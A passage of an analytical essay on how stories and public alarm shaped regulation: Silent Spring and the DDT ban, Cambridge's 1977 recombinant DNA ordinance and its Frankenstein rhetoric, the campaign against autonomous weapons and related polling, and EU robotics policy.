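The new pesticide act came four months after the order, so the order cannot have been based on it. The old law had mainly regulated labels and shipments between states. The new one extended federal control to pesticides sold within a single state and made it illegal to use a product against its label instructions. It also let EPA allow a banned pesticide in an emergency. In 1974 the agency permitted DDT against a moth attacking forests in the Northwest, but a year later it refused Louisiana's request for 2.25 million pounds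 to use on cotton.

### What happened to pesticide use

The ban on DDT lasted, and people's exposure fell. EPA's *New DDT Report Confirms Data Supporting 1972 Ban, Finds Situation Improving* (1975) found that Americans consumed about 86 per cent less DDT in their food in 1973 than in 1970. The average concentration in human fat fell from nearly 8 parts per million in 1971 to 5.9 in 1973. The ban took effect only at the end of 1972, so the long decline in spraying before it must explain much of the drop.

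Sales of pesticides as a whole, however, rose by more than 16 per cent in 1962, the year the book came out, and were still rising the following spring. Mart reports that farm use of all pesticides, including weedkillers, doubled between 1962 and 1994. Neither the book nor the ban, then, brought a lasting fall below the level that had alarmed Carson, though we can't tell from these figures whether use dipped in the years just after the 1972 DDT order.

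Environment & Society Portal's *Legacy of Rachel Carson's Silent Spring* is much more favourable, claiming that by 1975 the United States had banned or severely restricted every toxic chemical named in the book. That is true of DDT and several of its chemical relatives, but the claim is too broad. Carson also warned about organophosphates such as methyl parathion, and Ruckelshaus relied on this group to replace DDT. Farmers had replaced a poison that built up in wildlife with one more dangerous to the person spraying it. Carson had wanted them to use biological methods, such as releasing sterilised insects.

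Mart thinks Carson's caution helps explain the limited result. Because she and her supporters kept saying they opposed only the misuse of pesticides, readers could agree with her and still accept how most farms used them. *Rachel Carson and the rhetoric of revolution* (Hecht, 2019) argues that these conservative elements also made the book acceptable in the first place. A more radical book might have achieved less. Murray Bookchin's book, published the same year, covered many of the same hazards but blamed capitalism for them, and it had far less influence.

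### Who deserves the credit

Mart calls Carson the "godmother" of the EPA, the DDT ban and the 1972 pesticide act, but also asks why *Silent Spring* did not change more. American Heritage likewise says Carson set in motion the events that led to the ban.

The sociologists Meyer and Rohlinger (2012) argue in *Big Books and Social Movements* that stories tracing a movement to one famous book leave out much of what governments and political organisations did. In a comment on Dreier's *How Rachel Carson and Michael Harrington Changed the World*, Meyer called this "the Big Books myth" and added that there are more effective things to do than writing. A book is a convenient starting point because it has an author and a publication date, whereas years of meetings, petitions and lawsuits are harder to remember.

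The historian Chad Montrie, in *The Myth of Silent Spring*, traces environmentalism much further back, to labour unions, sportsmen's clubs and community groups that fought the effects of industry and growing cities. This is a strong objection to the idea that Carson founded the movement, but it is less relevant to pesticides in particular, since people could have long protested against pollution without knowing what DDT did to birds.

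On DDT, the criticism fits the years after 1967 best. Carson was dead by then, and the people who won the ban were scientists who studied eggshells, lawyers who sued, and judges who read the 1964 amendment in the lawyers' favour. The criticism fits the years from 1962 to 1964 less well, because Kennedy, Ribicoff and the newspapers cited *Silent Spring* at the time as a reason for the government's actions.

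The book and the movement also depended on each other. Protests against the spraying programmes had helped draw Carson back to pesticides. When *Silent Spring* came out, garden clubs across the country held meetings about it, and she cultivated a network of women who promoted her work. These groups brought the book more readers and had a stronger case to put to senators because of it.

If Carson had never published *Silent Spring*, insects would still have become resistant to DDT, and the fish would still have died in the Mississippi. EDF or a similar group would probably have gone to court eventually with much the same scientific evidence. A ban therefore seems likely even without the book, but perhaps some years later, since the Kennedy report and the 1964 amendment might both have taken longer. The fable made even less difference to the legal outcome. Carson could have cut it and kept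 all the evidence, though she might have lost some readers.

### The malaria charge

Some of Carson's later critics accept that she caused the ban and blame her for it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that opposes much government regulation, set up a website, RachelWasWrong.org, where it said that millions were suffering from malaria because one person had "sounded a false alarm". Michael Crichton, whose *Andromeda Strain* had frightened people about microbes, took the same side in his novel *State of Fear* (2004), in which a character says that banning DDT killed more people than Hitler. Hecht notes in *How to make a villain* that critics in the 1960s had mostly defended science's power over nature, while later critics were defending free markets.

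The order contradicts the simplest version of the charge. Ruckelshaus cancelled crop uses but let public health officials keep DDT to fight disease, saying they needed "an ample arsenal". EDF appealed this exemption and lost. He also wrote that the agency would not presume to regulate the needs of other countries, and the pesticide act did not apply to exports.

Exports of American DDT grew from 12 per cent of production in 1950 to 67 per cent in 1969, and the US aid agency and the United Nations bought large quantities for malaria control. Exports then halved, from about 70 million pounds in 1970 to 35 million in 1972. The American ban cannot have caused the drop, because it took effect only on the last day of 1972 and exempted exports.

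Mosquito resistance better explains why DDT's use against malaria declined. Stoll writes that farmers' overuse of DDT was making mosquitoes resistant in many places by the early 1970s, and that the World Health Organization reluctantly gave it up for that reason. Limiting DDT on crops could therefore have helped keep it effective against disease. Other countries also banned DDT, although Stoll says only the United States did. But the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty that restricts DDT worldwide, still allows countries to use it against disease-carrying insects.

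A more careful version of the charge, that the American ban discouraged the use of DDT abroad, is harder to dismiss. In 1971 Thomas Jukes, a chemist who had worked for American Cyanamid, predicted that a ban would create a worldwide prejudice against DDT and ruin the campaign against malaria. A ban can damage a product's reputation in places where it has no legal force, and aid agencies may avoid paying for something their own governments forbid. To show that people died as a result, a researcher would have to find countries where DDT still worked and officials wanted it but could not get it because of its reputation. Hecht adds that experts still disagree about how much DDT could help against malaria today.

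## Frankenstein in Cambridge: local and national law on recombinant DNA

Carson wrote her fable to introduce her own evidence, but a politician can also borrow a famous story to describe a danger its author never imagined. In June 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, began comparing gene-splicing experiments at Harvard University to Frankenstein. Eight months later the city passed the first American law on recombinant DNA research, according to *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025), a study of how historians recorded the dispute.

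### Harvard's planned laboratory

Harvard wanted to turn two rooms into a P3 laboratory, the second-highest of the four levels of physical containment in the new NIH guidelines. According to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the university told its neighbours little about the plan. In February 1976 it announced a public meeting in the classified advertisements of a local newspaper. The notice mentioned renovations for work on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but not recombinant DNA, and few people came.

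Harvard's biologists were already arguing about the planned laboratory. Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building might become infected, and Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if the university built it. Mark Ptashne, the molecular biologist who had proposed the laboratory, considered the danger purely hypothetical. Some of the worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a university committee review the project. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". One of Vellucci's secretaries noticed the story, and Vellucci called public hearings.

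Activists had been working on the issue for more than a year. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of protests against the Vietnam War, had told the Asilomar conference in an open letter that the public should take part in such decisions. In spring 1976 its chapter at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also in Cambridge, surveyed 150 technicians, students and other laboratory workers and drew attention to poor training, a lack of clean places to eat, missing health services and weak enforcement of safety rules.

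### The hearings

The first hearing took place on 23 June, the day NIH released its guidelines. High school students sang "This Land Is Your Land", and protesters held up a banner reading "No recombination without representation". Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", by which he meant jargon, and demanded to know whether they could guarantee that there was no risk.

Ptashne replied that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. According to the recordings in Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), councillor David Clem asked him what the hell he would do if one did. "Don't put it in the sewer," Vellucci called out. Even Ptashne laughed, but Vellucci was seriously concerned about what went into the sewers. He remembered waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River, and Harvard had admitted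 putting chemicals down the drain.

Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who belonged to Science for the People, testified that people in his laboratory got sick. He also objected that the scientists who wanted to do the experiments had written the safety rules, which he compared to letting the tobacco industry write guidelines for tobacco. Maxine Singer, who had helped raise the alarm about gene splicing in 1973, was there to explain the NIH guidelines. She said she was surprised to find herself among the people who supposedly weren't concerned.

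Vellucci proposed banning all recombinant DNA work in the city for two years. Ptashne protested that this would stop almost every experiment in Harvard's biochemistry department, including some that nobody had called dangerous. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). The activists, writing within weeks of the vote, complained that the other experiments were continuing, which conflicts with Scheffler's description of a halt to all recombinant DNA work.

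The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It probably delayed little research, because MIT's P3 laboratory was not ready until late December and Harvard's was due to open the following June, as The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported.

### Why the mayor chose Frankenstein

In the press release announcing the hearings, Vellucci warned of a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator". In a television documentary he imagined "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". He told the first hearing that some people thought his references to Frankenstein were a joke, but that he was describing what might happen when scientists put genes together in a new way.

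Scientists used the image too. In a 1976 letter to *Science*, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff asked why, if Dr Frankenstein had to go on making little monsters, he should "pick E. coli as the womb". His question was a practical one, because E. coli lives in the human gut.

The press readily used the Frankenstein comparison. A week before the first hearing, it asked in one headline whether Harvard was the proper place for "Frankenstein tinkering" and announced in another that the city would investigate the "Harvard Frankenstein-Lab". When the city let the research go ahead, *The Times* of London reported on its front page that the "Frankenstein project" had been approved.

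In May 1977 Vellucci told Rae Goodell, a communication researcher collecting interviews about the dispute, that newspapers and television "were never satisfied unless I gave them that touch of Frankenstein", so he "played Frankenstein to the high heavens". He had little reason to invent this, since it made him look calculating, so the interview is good evidence that he used the monster to get publicity. Nothing he said in it suggests that Shelley's novel had made him afraid of the research. He used "Frankenstein" as the name of the monster, as people who know the films often do, although in the novel it is the scientist's name.

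That same month Vellucci wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences about a "strange, orange-eyed creature" supposedly seen in New England. Leber takes the letter as a sign that such scenarios caused real fear for a while. The letter seems more likely to have been another performance, given what Vellucci told Goodell.

Fiction had a clearer effect on Ackermann. She told Goodell in March 1977 that *The Andromeda Strain*, which she had recently seen on television, had added to her doubts about the laboratory. But Harvard's biologists were already objecting, and they had invited her to the meeting where she learned of the plan, so Distillations overstates the film's role when it calls it the "inciting incident" of the whole affair. The film didn't settle her opinion either, as she later steered through the council the law that allowed the research and called the work "worthwhile".

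### The mayor against the university

Vellucci was sincerely concerned about gene splicing, and the issue also gave him a popular fight with Harvard, which he had been attacking for years. He had proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, and he thought the universities needed "constant pressure" because they could do so much for the city. His supporters lived in industrial East Cambridge, where many people felt that nobody considered their health when deciding where to put workplaces. He strongly suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work.

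Ann Arbor's council also debated recombinant DNA, and the University of Michigan wanted to continue the research for many of the same reasons as Harvard. Eisendrath (1977) reported that Ann Arbor's mayor, a soft-spoken biology professor, quietly shelved a motion after learning that it would lose. The debate there was polite, while Cambridge had what Eisendrath called a brawl and attracted a national following. The contrast suggests that local politics mattered a great deal, but it can't show whether Vellucci himself or his Frankenstein imagery made the difference, because Ann Arbor had neither.

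Without the Frankenstein remarks, Cambridge would still have had the *Phoenix* article, feuding Harvard biologists and a mayor who enjoyed confronting the university. It would very probably still have held hearings, perhaps with less media coverage. The moratorium passed by a single vote, so the extra publicity could have mattered, but nobody has shown that it changed a councillor's vote.

### A jury of residents

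The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the danger to residents. Science for the People reported that nine people joined it in August, but Distillations and Cambridge Day (2026) count seven. The members, none of whom did biological research, included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a physician and a former mayor. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University scholar who later wrote a history of the controversy, was sympathetic to Science for the People.

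The board worked like a jury. It met twice a week for about four months and cross-examined scientists from both sides. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. It required the research to be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt".

Harvard and MIT campaigned too. Their scientists set up stalls in the street and showed city representatives around the laboratories, and several eminent biologists wrote to Vellucci. Goodell later argued that people had exaggerated how new the Cambridge episode was. The city had used citizens' committees before, and the same scientists who had argued inside Harvard dominated the public debate.

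In January 1977, the board unanimously recommended letting the research continue under rules somewhat stricter than NIH's. It decided how to contain the organisms, who should inspect the laboratories and whom the scientists should answer to. It described the "philosophical issues" raised by genetic engineering as outside its task, so it declined to answer the question that Frankenstein most naturally raises, whether scientists should create new forms of life at all.

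### From guidelines to law

On 7 February the council rejected Vellucci's last attempt at a complete ban. He then joined the other eight members in voting for the board's rules, but filed an affidavit stating his opposition. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) contains the text of the rules. The table compares its main provisions with the federal guidelines.

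| Subject | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Researchers with NIH funding | Everyone doing such experiments in the city |
| Riskiest work | Some experiments banned, others allowed with strict containment | Nothing that needed more than P3 with EK2 |
| Work in P3 laboratories | Level of biological containment depended on the experiment | At least EK2 |
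| Review committee at each institution | Required | Required, with a technicians' representative and an outside resident whom the city's health board approved |
| Later relaxation of the rules | Decided by NIH | Also needed a city committee's approval |
| Penalty | Loss of funding | $200 a day and possible closure |

The new Cambridge Biohazards Committee reviewed proposals and visited laboratories. Institutions had to write a safety manual, train all laboratory staff and test their bacteria for purity and antibiotic resistance. They had to try to detect any escaped organisms in their workers, including in the gut, and report unusual illnesses to the city. Laboratories working at P2 or P3 also had to be free of rodents and insects.

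The provisions on training, technicians, health and enforcement closely match the complaints in Science for the People's survey, though this doesn't prove that the board took them from it. They concern workplace safety much more than the fear of creating monsters.

The city's limit on risky work meant that nobody in Cambridge could put random fragments of human DNA into bacteria, because NIH required containment above that limit for such experiments. The virologist David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that he wanted to do research that was "legal by NIH" standards but illegal in the city. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. The city's health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, was unsympathetic. He thought that if scientists lacked organisms that were safe enough, they had a reason to create some.

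### Why Congress passed nothing

Vellucci also asked Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts for a congressional investigation. Kennedy was already concerned that the NIH guidelines did not bind private companies. He asked Donald Fredrickson, the head of NIH, whether industry was taking equally strict precautions. Fredrickson thought it probably was but admitted he did not know.

In March 1977 a federal committee recommended legislation, and President Carter's administration asked Congress for strict controls. Members introduced more than a dozen bills that year. Leber thinks the greatest effect of the Cambridge dispute was probably the pressure it put on Washington. The Frankenstein image may have contributed to that pressure, to the extent that it helped make a local quarrel national news. But the gap in the guidelines was a good reason for a law even without the image.

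The public's worries also went beyond laboratory safety. At a National Academy of Sciences forum that March, speakers warned about human cloning, and protesters unfurled a banner quoting Hitler on creating the perfect race. The Harvard biologist George Wald, a critic of the research, regretted that people turned "with relief" to safety because it was easier to handle. The larger questions were too distant to write into a bill.

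In September 1977 Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill. Other bills survived until 1980, each weaker than the last, but none passed. *Distillations* calls lobbying by scientists a huge factor in their failure. Several Asilomar organisers testified repeatedly, and James Watson campaigned against any legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. King pointed out that some scientists who spoke of freedom of research were also filing patents and starting companies.

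By then the lobbyists could also cite growing evidence that the altered bacteria were unlikely to spread, and politicians had a reason to want the work to continue because it might produce human insulin. The effects of the lobbying and the evidence are hard to separate, because the scientists used the evidence to lobby. Cambridge had passed its law within eight months, when much less was known. Congress moved more slowly, and in the meantime the work came to look less dangerous and more beneficial.

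### What the companies wanted

In 1978 Cambridge inadvertently repealed its recombinant DNA ordinance by passing another ordinance. According to Scheffler, the mistake was noticed in 1980 because of a letter from Biogen, a biotechnology company that wanted to open a laboratory in the city. Biogen then helped the city revise the rules.

One investor had suggested that Biogen go elsewhere, but its American advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. One of its executives also argued that in Cambridge "the battle" had already been fought, while nearby cities were unpredictable. Another company, the Genetics Institute, met that unpredictability in Somerville, which had no rules, when 200 residents turned up to question its plans. It gave up on that site and faced another fight in Boston before settling in Cambridge in 1982.

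Cambridge officials discovered that some sewer pipes near Biogen's site were wooden, more than a century old and prone to leaking into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste and accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It objected to an annual public permit review because it was about to spend millions on the building. The council settled on annual inspections and passed the revised ordinance 8–1 in April 1981, with Vellucci opposed.

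The rules did not prevent every mistake. In June 1982 a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president took samples from nearby sewers. Biogen said the bacteria were harmless, and its pilot factory opened the following year. By then Vellucci had changed his mind, and at the ribbon-cutting he joked about the taxes the company would pay.

Investors would pay for scientists, but companies often needed bank loans to build laboratories. Banks worried that protests might delay construction, so they asked the city for proof that a company had its permits. The industry's trade group, the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, later offered towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's, and in 2009 it began rating towns by how ready they were for biotechnology. About ninety communities in the Boston area had such rules by 2024.

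Cambridge's experience is strong evidence against the claim that rules prompted by fear only obstruct a technology, but weaker evidence that the city's rules caused its biotechnology boom. The universities would have attracted companies anyway, and California's industry grew quickly in towns with lighter regulation. The certainty that the ordinance provided was also valuable partly because the earlier scare had made neighbours and lenders nervous, so the ordinance helped to solve a problem that the dispute had made worse. A company in a place with no history of protest might have gained much less from such an ordinance.

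### Whether it was worth the trouble

Watson came to regret the moratorium he had supported in 1974. Harvard's experience supports the scientists who thought the whole affair a waste. By the time Harvard's new laboratory was ready, NIH had relaxed its rules, so Ptashne could do his experiments in an ordinary laboratory and nobody used the new one for P3 work. According to Cambridge Day, recombinant DNA has caused no known public health crises in Cambridge or anywhere else.

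Regulation disrupted some research. Harvard biologists borrowed space at MIT and elsewhere until their own laboratory was finished. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard scientist who helped found Biogen, feared delays in Cambridge and took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare laboratory. The city's oversight was cheap. Vellucci estimated that the new committee would cost between $11,000 and $24,000 a year. A Harvard official expected it to cost more, but NIH was giving the university $500,000 for the laboratory alone.

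George Church, who was Gilbert's student at the time and later became a Harvard genetics professor, thinks people were both too afraid and not afraid enough. He told The Harvard Crimson that almost all the debate was about accidental release, and that people ignored the possibility of someone altering DNA to cause harm. Frankenstein was a poor guide to that danger because Shelley's scientist never meant to hurt anyone.

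## The campaign against killer robots

Historians have had to judge the influence of *Frankenstein* in Cambridge and of *The Day After* on Reagan from diaries, minutes and old interviews. The political scientist Charli Carpenter could observe fiction and arms control interacting as it happened. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, she interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attended their main events. She also polled the public, so readers can compare what campaigners and journalists said with what ordinary people thought.

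### Real robots came first

An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, unlike a remote-controlled drone, which may fly and land by itself but attacks only what a person chooses. The United Nations expert group on the subject has provisionally agreed to describe such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). It need not look like a robot or be especially sophisticated. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023) gives the example of Israel's Harpy, a flying bomb that searches for enemy radar and dives onto it. The people who launch it cannot call it off once it has found a match.

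Supporters expect these weapons to react faster than people, need fewer staff and keep working when the enemy jams communications. Opponents fear that the weapons will kill civilians by mistake or start a fight nobody intended, and that no one could fairly be held responsible. Some also think it is degrading for a machine to decide to kill someone, because a machine cannot understand what a life is worth.

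In Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor*, named after the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, Carpenter calls it a myth that campaigners were reacting to hype. She traces their concern to 2009, when the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers, warned that real military robots were taking people out of targeting decisions. The committee's mission statement does not mention science fiction. In 2012, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban, and a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the following spring.

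The mission statement is weak evidence, because scientists who wanted governments to take them seriously had good reason to leave out the Terminator. The dates are more convincing. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, but no comparable campaign followed for 25 years, and by 2009 the robots themselves had changed.

### Terminators, RoboCop and *Slaughterbots*

Journalists immediately began referring to the films. *The Economist* headlined a 2013 piece "Terminator or Robocop?", and when diplomats met to discuss the weapons in May 2014, the *Wall Street Journal* announced "Judgment Day for Killer Robots". News reports about a possible treaty often carried pictures of machines from the films. Carpenter wrote in Duck of Minerva that the media and independent bloggers were responsible for most of this, not the campaign's member organisations.

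The campaigners used science fiction themselves, though. They had chosen the name "killer robots", and Carpenter gathered from talking to them that they had done so mainly to interest the press. In 2014 Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, published an article on its website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and another for Human Rights Watch called "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Vellucci had used Frankenstein in much the same way. Fiction got a complicated subject into the newspapers, whether or not it had caused anyone's concern.

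Opponents of a ban also used it to accuse the campaign of scaremongering, just as the chemical industry had used Carson's invented town to dismiss her evidence.

American films and television portray armed robots in many ways, and Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, asks why the robot uprising became the image that campaigners and journalists used. She suspects that people were already uneasy about machines killing on their own and chose the story that fitted. Paul Scharre, who writes about military technology, gives the *Terminator* films a larger role. In a passage quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian security institute, he says he is "continually struck" by their influence on the debate and wonders how it would have gone if James Cameron had never made them.

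*Slaughterbots*, unlike *The Terminator*, was made to influence policy. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, released the short film in November 2017 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An executive shows an applauding audience a drone that fits in his palm, recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. At the end Russell appears as himself and urges viewers to act. Campaigners showed the film to diplomats in Geneva the month it was released.

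Its drones are much closer than the Terminator to the weapons that diplomats were discussing. The horror comes from people using them as designed, not from the drones rebelling. But the film cannot have started the talks, because governments had already held expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The film might still have made some delegations more determined, but nobody surveyed the diplomats before and after they saw it, and there is no known document in which a government credits it with a change of position.

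### Jokes between opponents

Carpenter also noticed that people on opposite sides of the debate joked about science fiction. She suggested that the silliness could "take the edge off" an argument that might otherwise become uglier. It also reminded people who disagreed about very serious matters that they were all nerds. She called this effect, which has little to do with fear, a "lubricant" and admitted that she had no good name for it. It was missing from Neumann and Nexon's scheme for classifying fiction's influence on politics.

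Researchers can learn about these jokes only by attending the meetings, because nobody records them in the minutes. Their effect is also hard to test. Carpenter had no similar meetings without jokes to compare, so she could describe how people behaved but not show that the joking helped them make progress.

### Does the name frighten people?

In a survey of 1,000 Americans, which they summarised for Good Authority, Young and Carpenter varied the name of the weapons and when the questions mentioned films. They found no sign that talk of killer robots was turning the public against the weapons, an effect that critics of the campaign had assumed.

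The first test examined whether the wording affected people's attitudes. In her first report on it, in 2013, Carpenter said that half the respondents had answered a question about "autonomous weapons" and the other half one about "killer robots". Another question compared dry military language about weapons with a version about "lethal robots". The differences in responses were within the margin of error, and Young and Carpenter found the same after controlling for other influences on attitudes. There was also no sign that the name "killer robots" had backfired by making the subject sound like a comic book.

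For the second test, they gave people a list of popular films and series, several about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample got the list before the questions about weapons and half afterwards, so only the first group had been reminded of the films when they gave their opinions. Across the whole sample, the reminder made no significant difference to those opinions.

The exception was the heavy viewers, who were even more hostile to the weapons if the list came first. Their taste in films can't easily explain the increase, because the two groups were meant to differ only in the order of the questions.

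Respondents could also explain their views in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans dislike the weapons themselves, and that the campaign's language has little influence on their opinion.

That is probably right about the language, but not necessarily about the films themselves. A list of titles exposes people to very little fiction, and most adults had known what a Terminator was for years before anyone polled them. The experiment shows that reminding people of the films adds little to what they already think. It doesn't answer Scharre's question about what they would think if the films did not exist.

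### The argument over how to ask

Polls matter in this debate partly because the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war from 1899, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Human Rights Watch argued that killer robots would violate the clause. In Carpenter's 2013 survey, about 55 per cent of Americans opposed the weapons, which seemed to support that argument.

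Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, repeated a version of her question, but first told some respondents that autonomous weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Support was higher among these respondents. Among those told neither, 48 per cent opposed the weapons and 38 per cent favoured them. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience.

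Carpenter objected that he had led his respondents. His scenarios gave reasons to want the weapons but never mentioned dead civilians or malfunctions, and describing only the advantages can shift a poll. She also thought he had measured the wrong thing by asking people "to turn their consciences off long enough to answer". Conscience, she argued, is what people believe to be right, but he had asked what they would accept if it were useful.

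Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure conscience. He had tested only favourable scenarios because her survey had already shown that people were opposed, and he wanted to find out how firm the opposition was. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so an unprompted answer may be a passing reaction. In a real debate, politicians and generals would make the arguments he had supplied. He added that a plain question is also biased, because a person who dislikes all weapons will object to autonomous ones without caring about the autonomy.

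Carpenter and Horowitz were mostly answering different questions. Carpenter's method is better for finding out what people think now, and Horowitz's for predicting what might happen once a government starts to argue for the weapons. Both found more opposition than support at the outset. But in Horowitz's study, a sentence or two about protecting troops changed some people's views, which suggests that decades of films have not fixed public opinion.

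### A stupid machine, not a rebellious one

*Algorithmic Aversion?* looked further into why people object. In June 2022, the study had 999 American adults read one of five versions of a scenario in which a United Nations force is fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force's commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village, and can use either a drone whose pilot picks the target or one whose computer does. Respondents then said which drone they preferred.

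| Group | What respondents learned | Choice of the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Civilians might die by mistake, with no figures | 7 per cent |
| Equal risk | Both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents | Odds about twice the control group's |
| Equal risk and responsibility | The same, and officers would answer for unlawful deaths | About the same as with equal risk |
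| Unequal risk | The piloted drone was somewhat more likely to make the mistake | Odds about ten times the equal-risk group's |
| Highly unequal risk | The piloted drone was much more likely to make it | No significant further rise |

Together, those odds imply that support rose from 7 per cent to roughly 60 per cent when people heard that the autonomous drone was even slightly safer for civilians. A separate group of 300 people, asked to guess the risks, put the chance of a mistaken target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Many respondents also said, in their own words, that a computer could not tell civilians from fighters.

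Responsibility seemed to matter less. In another sample, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but people who thought so were no less likely to choose it. A month later, the researchers asked 836 of the original respondents about human dignity, including whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans. They found limited evidence that people who cared more about dignity were more opposed.

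Many people still opposed the safer machine, so fear of error does not fully explain their opposition. In a 2020 Ipsos poll that asked opponents around the world for their reasons, 66 per cent agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line" and only 42 per cent worried about technical failures. Agreeing with a moral statement in a poll is easier than sticking to it when the alternative is more dead civilians. Carpenter might answer that the experiment had again supplied an argument for the weapons, this time a humanitarian one.

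The study suggests that films about robots running amok may have contributed to the belief that autonomous weapons make more mistakes, but it did not test this. If they did, that is a problem for the campaign, because opposition based on that belief could fade as the weapons improve, however vivid the films' images are.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In 2023 they told the expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations report. That wording left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. A draft resolution in the General Assembly's 80th session, which opened in 2025, called for finishing the elements "with a view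 to future negotiations".

The group finished in September 2026 and, according to a United Nations transcript, reached consensus on a set of elements. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a good enough basis to begin negotiating a treaty.

That decision fell to a review conference in Geneva in November. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked delegates for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). A clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the plan was weakened over the last two days. The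 "protocol" became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, the text still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The expert group has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write the instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear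 mandate to negotiate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which had made *Slaughterbots* nine years earlier, called the outcome "an empty agreement".

More than a decade of Terminator and killer-robot imagery has not produced a binding international rule on autonomous weapons, but it would be unfair to blame the imagery. Stop Killer Robots' own count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, lists 98 governments that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The obstacle was a few military powers with a veto, and more public alarm in those 98 countries would not have removed it. The imagery does not explain much of the support either. Drones in Ukraine and other wars have given governments a more pressing reason to worry than any film. Without *The Terminator*, the campaign might have had fewer headlines, but it would still have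 had the roboticists' warnings of 2009 and the Human Rights Watch report.

Løvold expects governments that want a treaty to pursue it outside the convention, where Russia and the United States could not block it. Neither country would have to join it.

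## Stories cited by those who make AI policy

Campaigners against autonomous weapons used the Terminator to get into the newspapers. Officials who deal with AI have also cited stories. The European Parliament began a resolution on robots with a reference to Frankenstein's monster. A White House aide told reporters that President Biden had watched a Tom Cruise film, and a congressman played a clip from *The Matrix* at a hearing. Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. These examples show that the officials knew the stories, but it is much harder to show that any of them decided differently as a result.

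### Frankenstein and Asimov in a European resolution

The first recital of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) lists Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robot of the Czech writer Karel Čapek. It cites them as examples of how people have long "fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines". The recitals then cover robot sales, patents, jobs and the care of old people.

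The resolution was a request to the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, and was not itself a law. Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on who should pay when a robot causes damage. It also wanted a register of advanced robots, a European agency for robotics and AI, and possibly compulsory insurance like that for cars.

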